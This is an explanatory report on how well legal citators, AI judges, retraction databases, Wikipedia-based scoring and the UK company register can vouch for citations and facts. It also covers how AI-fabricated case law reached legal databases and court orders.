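Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary Law School, measured how often these judgements go wrong in a 2018 study of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, he started with 73 published decisions from January 1984 by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. He collected 357 links between these cases and later decisions that cited them, each marked as negative by at least one of the three citators. He then read the later decisions and compared his own assessments with the citators' labels.

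Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2019, reports that all three citators agreed there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. Some of the disagreement came from citators marking harmless citations as negative, which wastes a lawyer's time but doesn't hide any negative treatment.

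The omissions involved unpublished decisions, which may matter less to lawyers. Hellyer found a bigger problem in how the citators interpreted the decisions they did find. The Supreme Court had later overruled four of the cases in his data. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one citator labelled three as something other than overruled. Such mistakes could also lead to wrong labels on other decisions.

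The study covers one court and one month of decisions from 1984, and the services may have changed in the eight years since he published it. His sample also leaves out any negative treatment that all three citators missed, so the true miss rates could be higher. But most of the relationships did not involve a case losing its authority. A later study reused 239 of them, and in 156 the court had only limited or distinguished the older case, or declined to follow it. Only 30 involved an overruling, reversal or similar event. A citator that misses a third of negative relationships therefore does not necessarily present a third of overruled cases as good law.

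There seems to be no later independent test on this scale. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports that Filevine, a legal software company, has built its own AI citator, after earlier attempts by vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage. The Filevine manager who led the work still pointed to Hellyer's study as evidence that the established services disagree, a claim Filevine has an obvious interest in making.

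LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) is newer, but it is a vendor's comparison of its own product with a competitor's, and it counts flags without checking whether they are right. It covers 1,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 returned by a search for "admissibility of evidence". Shepard's marks 2.6% of them as no longer good law and KeyCite 2.4%. LexisNexis calls the rates nearly identical but doesn't report whether the two services flagged the same cases. KeyCite leaves 77.3% of the cases without any flag, which means either that they have received no negative treatment or that KeyCite hasn't recorded it.

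These figures allow a rough estimate of how much delay matters. If the decisions are spread evenly over the period, their average age is about 12 years, and about 0.2% lose their authority each year. With the 29-day delay in the *Dunmore* example, fewer than 2 in 10,000 citations would be to cases that had lost their authority but were not yet marked as such. But about 250 of those 10,000 cases would be bad law, and a citator that mislabelled one in ten of them would give 25 wrong answers. Misjudgement is probably the greater danger for older cases, while delay matters more for recent decisions still open to appeal.

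### Language models as citators

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models could do the editors' labelling. They removed the relationships Hellyer considered ambiguous from his data, which left 329. CourtListener had the text of the later decision for 239 of these. The models had to classify how the later court treated the older case, using either 16 detailed labels or five broad categories. The answer key accepted more than one label for some relationships.

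Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. But a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would get about 65% on the broad categories, because 156 of the 239 relationships are in that category.

A lawyer would care most about the 30 relationships in which the older case had lost its authority. Gemini identified 21 of them and wrongly included four other relationships. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini recognised only two of the six direct overrulings. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

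Some of the errors came from confusing what a court said about a case with what it said about a party's argument. In a decision citing *Kail v. Heckler*, the court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail* too broadly. The model treated this as the court narrowing *Kail* itself.

The test covers only part of a citator's work. In every example, somebody had already found the later decision, and at least one commercial citator had marked it as negative. A working citator would have to pick out the few damaging decisions from many harmless ones, but only 10 relationships in the data were neutral, and Gemini recognised half of those. It is also unclear how much text the models were given. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that they supplied only the relevant paragraphs and in another that they supplied the whole decision, which would be a harder test.

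### Temporal validity in Ukrainian law

A program could avoid some of this interpretation with statutes, where it would only need the dates between which each version was in force. Volodymyr Ovcharov proposed such a measure for Ukrainian law in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*. He scores each citation on whether the provision exists, whether courts cite it in similar cases, and whether it was in force on the relevant date:

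quality = exists × ½ (relevant + in force)

Each term is 1 or 0. A real and relevant provision that the legislature had already repealed would score 1 × ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5, which seems high for a rule that no longer applies.

Ovcharov never computed the relevance and date terms, so the temporal measure has no accuracy figure. The program that built his training examples labelled "anachronism" used no dates and only replaced the cited provision with a random one from another legal code.

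Ovcharov did compute the existence term, and the result depended heavily on when he checked. Four language models answered 100 legal questions each, and he looked up the statutes they cited in a collection of citations extracted from Ukraine's register of court decisions. With the May 2026 version of the collection, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, the collection had grown from about 467,000 citation records to 331 million. When he checked the same answers against the new version, the range fell to 0.1% to 1.1%.

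The new version still lacked four of the cited provisions. A separate register of legislation showed that two had article numbers beyond the end of their codes and that one was real. The fourth was Article 261 of the Labour Code, which runs to Article 265. No edition in the register contains Articles 261, 262 or 264. Ovcharov suspects that the legislature repealed Article 261, but he could not rule out that the register was incomplete. If he is right, the model cited a repealed rule, and an existence check made it look invented.

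### AI judges that trust an incomplete record

A missing entry can also mislead a checker that has better evidence available. Developers sometimes use a second language model, called a judge, to check a first model's answers, and give the judge a list of which documents have replaced which. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what judges do when that list has gaps.

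The test used 48 cases in which one Request for Comments, a numbered document that sets out internet standards, had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited the older document. The same answer was right for a date before the replacement and wrong for a date after it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

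Given a correct list, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A lookup in the list would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the list, so it showed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | List says "in force" | List says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
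|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete list than with no list at all. "No replacement recorded" was true but helped little, and the judges still treated the missing entry as evidence that the document was current.

The warning restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 older documents as replaced when a newer document had only updated them. It made the same number of these mistakes with no list and none with the list without the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the list, even where it was right, instead of weighing it against the texts.

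The test is small and uses only one kind of document. The judges again made fewer catches when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped.

### Retracted papers

Science has nothing quite like a citator. Kirschenfeld noted in 2016 that medical indexes did not label how later articles had treated earlier ones. Retraction is a much cruder signal because it depends on a journal deciding to withdraw a paper. Until the journal acts, a check on whether the paper still holds will find nothing wrong, even if other researchers have already refuted it.

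After a journal publishes a retraction notice, the publisher can register it with Crossref, or the curators of the Retraction Watch database can find it and add an entry. Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired that database and would keep it open to the public. PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, labels retracted papers itself, so a notice has to reach it separately.

Crossref's two sets of retraction records, one from publishers and one from Retraction Watch, don't fully agree. Tesseract Academy, on a web page that hasn't been peer-reviewed, counts 80,705 papers marked as retracted in at least one set. Of these, 58,449 (72%) are marked in both, 20,458 only in the publishers' data and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch. If all the marks are correct, a tool that used only Retraction Watch would miss about 25% of the retractions, and one that used only the publishers' data would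 miss about 2%.

Some retraction marks may be missing or wrong, however. In 2026, users of Crossref's community forum asked about retracted World Scientific articles whose records nobody had updated, and 18 Elsevier articles that might have been marked as retracted by mistake. These questions don't show how common such errors are or how long they last.

Other services then copy these records. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, flags retracted studies in its database of clinical trials using Retraction Watch data obtained through Crossref, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. Readers of Cochrane's database therefore rely on the journal, the curators, Crossref and Cochrane all to record or pass on each retraction correctly. Notices don't always change what people cite. The same page describes a 2026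 study of 151 papers with retractions or other editorial notices, which found that the notices had no effect on citation rates.

Language models without access to current records have done badly at identifying retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They very rarely made the opposite mistake, with only 28 false claims of retraction in a test on 34,070 sound articles. An offline model's answer that a paper has not been retracted is therefore almost no evidence that this is true, because the models gave the same answer for most retracted papers.

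Models also use retracted work when no one asks about its status. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. In another 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. These models are now old, and the results may not apply to current systems that search the web before answering.

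*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI systems that write research papers. It takes the number of retracted works that a text cites as support without a warning, divides it by the number of all supporting citations, and subtracts the result from 1. A text with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The score depends on the retraction records available on the day of the check. If a journal retracts a second of the 20 papers next month, the same text falls to 0.90 once the records list the retraction.

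### Dating a check and repeating it

A checker can reduce this risk by noting the version of the source and the date of the query, and by repeating the check shortly before relying on the citation. In the *Dunmore* example, a note reading "citator data of 1 March, queried 16 March" would have shown the lawyer that the tool's data did not cover the previous two weeks. Repeating the query helps only if the data have changed in the meantime. The tool would have given the lawyer the same wrong answer every day from 3 to 31 March.

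Even if a checker notes the version, it may not be available later. Ovcharov could not rerun his first test because a routine update had overwritten the May data. He recommends publishing the number of records and the collection date with every score. A checker who may later have to defend a result should also save the response itself.

Even a new citator check can show the wrong status for a case, so a lawyer who relies heavily on the case should read the later decisions that discuss it. A court can also overrule the case after the lawyer files the brief, which is a reason to check again before the hearing.

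## How far can a knowledge base or public register vouch for a fact?

With a citation, a checker knows what to look up, but most of what a language model writes has none. Even when a model cites sources, a cited sentence may be no more likely to be right than an uncited one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined biographies from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and found citations on 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not.

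When a claim has no citation, a program checking it has to find the evidence itself, in an encyclopedia, on the web or in an official register. How strongly a match supports the claim depends on how the source got its entries.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

Min and colleagues asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and an older model, InstructGPT, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT also split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the splits. A second group of annotators marked each statement as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person.

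One sentence listed three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared. It became eight statements. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in *ASAP*. It didn't support her appearances in the other two programmes, so the annotators marked the statements that these were TV shows as irrelevant. The score is a simple fraction:

score = statements the source supports / all statements in the text

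The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. The published totals add up only if irrelevant statements stay in the denominator, so those statements count against the model. A model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model with one statement and the question "True or False?" Min and colleagues treated the annotators' label as correct when the program's label differed. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the statements, depending on the model that wrote them.

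The best versions of the program produced overall scores within two percentage points of the human scores. An overall score can be close even when individual labels are wrong, because a wrongly accepted statement cancels out a wrongly rejected one. On Perplexity's biographies, one version's score was within 0.1 points of the human score, although its F1 for finding unsupported statements was only 51.1%.

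SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's designers wanted a source that was accessible and up to date. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites vague ones so that they make sense alone, and drops irrelevant ones. It then writes search queries for each remaining fact and judges it from the results.

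SAFE's score also rewards completeness, because a model could get 100% on FActScore by making a single supported statement. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that have support. Recall is the number of supported statements divided by K, the number a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set at 40, an answer with 24 supported statements out of 30 has a precision of 80%, a recall of 60% and a score of about 69%.

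Splitting can also create errors. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied FActScore's splitting method to medical answers. One answer advised that if certain tests were rare, a doctor might recommend a specialist. The method extracted the statement "The tests are rare", which the answer never made. In three answers the researchers examined closely, only 14 of the 75 extracted statements were valid.

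### What the two labels mean

"Supported" means the retrieved evidence agrees with the statement. "Not supported" covers everything else, including statements that the source contradicts and statements on subjects it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported statements. For 13 of them, they found a sentence in Wikipedia that contradicted the statement. For another seven, they relied on the absence of any mention in Wikipedia. The other ten were subjective or irrelevant statements, annotators' mistakes and a case in which Wikipedia was wrong.

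Those seven cases rest on the closed-world assumption, which is more reasonable for some facts than for others. Perplexity wrote that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions it. Those omissions are some evidence against the claim, since such pages often list roles and casts. Perplexity also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Wikipedia isn't meant to list everyone's donations, so the lack of a mention there shows very little.

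Two statements from the same study show how the source can produce both kinds of error. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Google Books lists the memoir, but Wikipedia didn't mention it, so the true statement failed. Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a first film. He had won only one, as Wikipedia's table of awards showed, but a sentence in the article said "various" and cited a news report that didn't support it, so the false statement passed.

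The annotators saw both the sentence and the table, and marked Perplexity's statement as unsupported. A program that retrieved only the sentence would have marked it as supported. It would then have labelled both statements wrongly, yet its score for the pair would be 50%, the share that is true.

How many unsupported statements are true depends on the subject. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 such statements that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found support for three, including the one about Wardere's memoir. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a language model write encyclopedia articles from what it learned in training. For 311 subjects that had no Wikipedia article but did have usable web evidence, its check rated 57.6% of the content true, 0.6% false and 41.8% unverifiable. A check with only two labels would combine the last two groups as 42.4% "not supported", although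 nearly all of that content was unverifiable rather than shown to be false.

Annotators can also disagree about what a source supports. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, and he patented a metal detector in 1931. But Alexander Graham Bell had invented one in 1881, and Fischer commercialised the device. Two annotators disagreed on whether Wikipedia supports the statement that Fischer is an inventor, which a program relying on the title would accept.

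### The same text against different sources

The label describes agreement with a source, so a text's score can change a lot when only the source changes. The table shows two tests in which researchers kept the text the same.

| Text | What the checker compared it with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies by the model Llama 3.1 8B | Web search results | 35.1% |
| The same biographies | The person's Wikipedia article | 14.0% |
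| AI-rewritten replies from doctors on Reddit | The doctor's original reply | 93.4% |
| The same replies | A collection of medical literature | 63.0% |
| The same replies | GPT-4o's own knowledge | 70.5% |
| The same replies | The own knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 95.1% |

The biographies come from a test in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). The test used VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute. Wikipedia supported about two-fifths of the statements that the web supported. The choice of source also changed the ranking of models. A model trained to be more factual scored slightly below one without that training when checked against the web, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia, so a developer's decision to use that training method could depend on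 the source.

The medical replies are from the study by Huang and colleagues. A language model had rewritten each doctor's answer without changing the advice, so the 93.4% shows mainly that the rewriting was faithful. Huang and colleagues found that true statements failed mainly because the checker had no relevant passage, so the drop to 63.0% doesn't mean that a third of the advice was wrong. They had removed Wikipedia from the collection after it returned plots of medical television dramas.

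Some earlier evidence suggested that the source mattered less. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and found that the counts of supported and unsupported statements correlated strongly with those from Google, at 0.93 and 0.82. But a correlation shows only that two counts rise and fall together, not that they are similar in size. If Wikipedia supported half as many statements as Google for every answer, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be half as high. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also found a strong correlation between two ways of searching the web, although only 17% of the pages from one appeared in the other. Changing the pages within one large source may therefore matter less than moving to a smaller source.

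Amatya and colleagues also had two people label 300 statements using the evidence available to VeriScore. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the statements VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In this test, a pass was a much better guide to the evidence than a fail. The annotators had to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere, so the test didn't measure whether the statements were true.

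Another recent method, *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), gives an AI-written article separate scores for how many of the facts in the matching Wikipedia article it covers and how many of its statements its own references support. A low first score and a high second one would suggest that the article reports its references accurately but omits much of what Wikipedia's editors consider important.

### How a source gets its entries

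Volunteers write Wikipedia and its structured database, Wikidata. Anyone can add or correct an entry, but nobody has to. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) found that Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, although scoring methods like FActScore assume that their source doesn't. The researchers took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used an AI tool to look for conflicts with the rest of the encyclopedia. The tool flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts in 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

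This figure is a minimum for contradictions, not an error rate, because the tool may have missed some conflicts and a mistake that Wikipedia repeats consistently doesn't produce one. Contradictions also affect the data sets researchers use to train and test fact-checking programs. In one of these, FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supports" were involved in a conflict, so the label depended on which Wikipedia article the annotator had used.

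Volunteers also write much more about some subjects than others. *FactNet* (2026), a database built from Wikidata and Wikipedia, covers 316 languages, but 71 of them supply 84.3% of its material, and the 151 with the smallest Wikipedias supply 2.9%. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that the error in FActScore varied with the length of the article and the language edition used as the source. True statements about a person with a short article in a small edition are therefore more likely to be marked as unsupported.

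In a second kind of source, the people or organisations concerned supply the entries. A company tells the company register who its directors are, and the sponsor of a clinical trial tells a trial register how many patients it plans to recruit. They usually know the facts better than any volunteer, but may have a reason to misstate them. A lookup shows what they declared and when, which can be valuable in itself, for example if a sponsor registers one main outcome and later publishes a different one.

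A third kind of entry records something the authority itself did. A patent office issues patents and a medical regulator issues licences, so their registers settle whether a patent or licence exists, but not whether the invention works or the doctor's diagnoses are right.

### The UK company register

Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies, keeps a register that mixes the second and third kinds. For a long time it published filings without checking who had sent them. Directors didn't have to prove their identity, so an entry could contain an invented name or a stranger's address. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* describes the registrar's recent strategy as a move away from being "a passive filing repository". Since March 2024 the registrar has removed 151,000 company addresses, which, according to *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, protects innocent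 people from identity hijacking.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar powers to query and reject information. It also introduced identity verification for directors, members of limited liability partnerships and "people with significant control", who own or control a company under tests set by law. A person can verify online with photo identification, such as a biometric passport, and a current address. Authorised firms, including some accountants, can also do the check. The person then receives a code that links their identity to each role they hold.

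Identity verification at Companies House was voluntary from 8 April 2025 and became compulsory on 18 November. New directors have needed a code since then, and existing directors had to supply theirs with the company's next annual confirmation statement. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to that statement, and 12.18 million appointments on the register (82.94%) were linked to a verified person. That leaves about 2.5 million appointments without one. These figures count appointments rather than people, since one person can hold several.

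Identity verification at Companies House has led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, about one for every 160 verified appointments. This is a rough guide to how often basic details were wrong, but the true rate was probably higher because people who had used a false name had no reason to come forward. The check also doesn't cover ownership or accounts. In *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*, the accountancy firm Hillier Hopkins says it is too early to tell and expects improvement mainly in new companies and new appointments.

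Some people and organisations that can affect an entry don't have to verify their identity yet. Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* lists limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and people who file documents on a company's behalf. Mondaq's *Company Law* reports that the registrar has postponed the requirement for this last group until November 2027 at the earliest. Companies House plans to mark entries where verification is overdue but has not set a start date, according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. Until marking begins, the lack of a warning doesn't mean the person has verified their identity.

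Suppose a model writes: "Orchard Row Ltd dates from 2019. Its director, Priya Nair, controls the company, which made a profit of £2 million last year." The company and director are fictional. The register would help to a different extent with each of the four claims in this passage.

| Claim | What the register holds | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|
| The company dates from 2019 | The registrar's record of its incorporation | The claim itself, because registration creates the company |
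| Nair is its director | A notice of her appointment | That someone filed the notice and, if she has verified, that a real person of that name holds the role on the register |
| Nair controls it | A declaration about who has significant control | What someone declared, but not whether another person gives her instructions |
| It made £2 million | The accounts it filed | What the accounts state, but not whether they are right |

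A missing verification doesn't show that Nair isn't the director either. Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA* explains that a director who acts without verifying commits an offence, but the appointment and the director's actions remain valid. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first such prosecutions. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that one of them had attended to board business and signed the company's accounts, and verified only about nine months after her deadline. She was a director throughout, so a program that treated "unverified" as "not a director" would have rejected a true claim.

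### Is an imperfect source better than none?

A model checks facts much less accurately without a source, which is a reason to use even an imperfect one. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it accepted so many statements that it estimated the score at 82.1%, compared with a human score of 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%, and its F1 for finding unsupported statements rose from 40.0% to 87.5%.

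This test favours Wikipedia, because the annotators who set the correct answers also worked from Wikipedia. A checker that repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes was therefore marked correct. But Min and colleagues' web search found support for only three of 30 rejected statements, even for little-known people, so most of the annotators' rejections were probably right. Newer models also store more facts than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the advantage of adding a source may have shrunk. But the two models in the medical test differed by almost 25 percentage points when they judged the same replies without a source, so it is not obviously safe to rely on a newer model alone.

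The objection is that a check, even if it removes many errors, can make the remaining ones harder to notice. A reader might doubt an unsourced sentence about Nadiadwala's awards, but if a program has marked it "supported", the reader has less reason to look at the table that contradicts it.

The label can also hide an error that came from the model rather than the source. Min and colleagues gave a checker the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia describes him as Canadian, but the checker accepted the statement even with retrieved passages, apparently because it associated the name with Nigeria. FaStFact, a faster method described in *ElementCheck* (2026), skips the search for some statements when the model is already confident about them, so they can pass without being compared with a source.

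Both arguments are partly right, and which matters more depends on how people use the result of the check. A newsroom that uses the labels to decide which statements an editor should examine first benefits from a source that is usually right. If it publishes everything marked "supported" without further reading, it also publishes the source's mistakes, with more confidence than before. Amatya and colleagues warn against using automatic scores alone to certify a system as reliable.

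A more specific label would reduce the problem. From "Agrees with the Wikipedia article of 3 May", readers can tell what the program compared and where to look next, while from "verified" they may think someone has established the fact. The same applies to the company register. If a bank sees there that Nair has verified her identity, it can be more confident that she is who she claims to be, but it still has to find out whether she controls Orchard Row or has lent her name to somebody who does.

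## Can fabricated material enter the source meant to expose it?

When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* on 22 June 2023, he attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Legal databases collect court orders along with their attachments, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis took in the full text of *Varghese* and turned the citations in it into live links. For a few days, a lawyer who searched either database for a phrase from the invented opinion could presumably have found it in a genuine court order.

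Both companies soon removed the text, added disclaimers and put the opinion back as an image, which people can read but can't search or click. This seems to have worked. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer, while Lexis counted 289 decisions citing *Mata* and Westlaw counted 265.

Castel's order included the opinion, so neither company had made a copying error. A database can therefore take in fabricated material by accurately copying a genuine document.

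### How legal databases mark invented citations

Since 2023, Westlaw and Lexis have each developed a routine for decisions that discuss suspect citations. UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that Westlaw adds an editor's note within a day or two of receiving such a decision. The note warns that the citations are unverified, were probably generated by AI tools that a party or lawyer used, and "are not attributable to the Court". Lexis was then introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned to tell users what was wrong with each citation, such as whether the whole case or only the quotation was fictional.

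Neither company means to link invented citations, but both have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case with the same number. A reader who sees a working link may take it as a sign that the invented case is in the database. Lexis designed its new system to prevent these false matches by not linking suspect citations.

On 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with its warning and Westlaw had 797. So at least 92 decisions had a warning on Lexis but not on Westlaw, either because Westlaw's editors hadn't marked them or because Westlaw didn't have them. Most of the difference came from state and territorial courts, where Lexis had marked 216 decisions and Westlaw 152. Charlotin's database, which has its own rules for inclusion, listed 1,058 American cases at about the same time. A decision without a warning may therefore still contain invented citations.

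### When the court itself cites an invented case

Castel reproduced *Varghese* to show what the lawyers had done. It is more serious when a court relies on an invented case to reach its decision, because later readers have less reason to doubt a judge's citations than a lawyer's.

Nonexistent case law made its way into a court order in a Georgia divorce. Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of it by publication, usually a newspaper notice, instead of having the papers delivered. The trial court refused. Writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) found that the refusal relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized an attorney. Lexis published the opinion with a notice that its editors had not yet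 reviewed the text. Publishing decisions this quickly keeps a database current, but readers can see a decision before any editor has had a chance to add a warning.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July 2025 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who weren't parties, misquoted the law and referred to four individuals who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. After the state complained, Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a corrected version, which he dated 20 July.

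The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, 503 F.2d 422, as a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for it and concluded either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong, according to News From The States. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) also said there seemed to be no case with that name or at that citation. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the decision "does not exist", as quoted in PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a partisan column. The Fifth Circuit also overturned a later injunction in the case and ordered the case transferred to another judge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

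In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity to draft the order, and that his chambers had mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual review and citation check. This explains the first version better than the second, which he issued after the state's complaint and still cited *Cousins*. His staff now print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, a step that would have revealed the problem with *Cousins*.

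Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in the same month. He had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then sent him a letter, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), describing quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited for them. He had also written that courts denied motions to dismiss in three cases where they had granted them. The lawyers did not allege that any of the cases was invented, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught these errors. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that this opinion too was a draft issued before review.

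Neals withdrew the opinion 23 days after issuing it. By then, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025).

### What remains after a judge withdraws an order

Both judges removed the faulty documents from public view and noted the removal on the docket (the court's list of filings in a case). Each clerk's office kept a copy. Neals filed a corrected opinion on 19 August, according to Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, with a footnote acknowledging the earlier draft. Wingate's first order also survives as an exhibit to Mississippi's motion asking him to restore it. He denied the motion, ruling that he had no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", the law firm Ropes & Gray reports. The Fifth Circuit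 had to get its copy of the order from the state.

The judges each said they had removed the documents so that no one, particularly people without lawyers, would rely on them in future cases. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked them to put the originals back so that the public could see what the courts had done.

The Outlook Therapeutics filing shows that the judges' concern is reasonable. But removing an order from the docket doesn't remove the copies other people have made or the filings that cite it. Someone checking one of those filings may search for the withdrawn opinion and find no text, just as they would for an invented case. They would have to read the docket to learn that the opinion was real and that the judge had withdrawn it. A copy left on the docket with a clear warning on every page would have met the judges' concern without creating this problem,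 as Castel's watermark did for *Varghese*.

A search for *Cousins*, a nonexistent case, can now turn up a federal court order that cites it and news reports about the order. A careless reader, or a program that counts mentions, could treat the order as evidence that the case exists. Fabricated academic references can gain false support in the same way, on a much larger scale.

### How a reference list can create a record

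Academic search engines extract the references from the papers they collect, match them where they can to works they already hold, and add up the matches to produce citation counts. Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" from references it can't match. Such an entry has a citation count but, Tay explains, no abstract and usually no link to the full text, because Google Scholar hasn't found the work itself.

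Google Scholar has good reasons for creating these entries. The work may exist only in print, or a small error may have prevented a match. Tay has such entries for his own blog posts, which are real but not something Google Scholar would normally index. But a user can't tell from the entry alone whether the work exists.

The ghost reference with 43 citations that Tay investigated names two researchers who had published on similar subjects, but neither wrote the work. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. If so, people probably created the ghost reference, perhaps by confusing two papers or copying a faulty reference. Tay isn't sure the dates are accurate, because the citing papers come from very poor sources. He suspects that people then copied the reference from one another or from Google Scholar, and that language models may have added their own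 versions.

Copying of this kind was common before language models. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. If one author made the mistake and 42 others copied it, all 43 citations come from a single error.

A ghost reference can also spread beyond Google Scholar. Some publishing platforms add a library link to every item in a bibliography. A reader who clicks the link may reach what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with an option to request the work from another library. The record was created automatically from the reference, so it adds no evidence that the work exists.

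In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found the same problem in a sample of more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly about AI in education. In 69 of them (2.16%), at least one reference could not be verified. Some of the unverifiable works still appeared in scholarly search systems because other papers had cited them.

### Indexes that list only matched works

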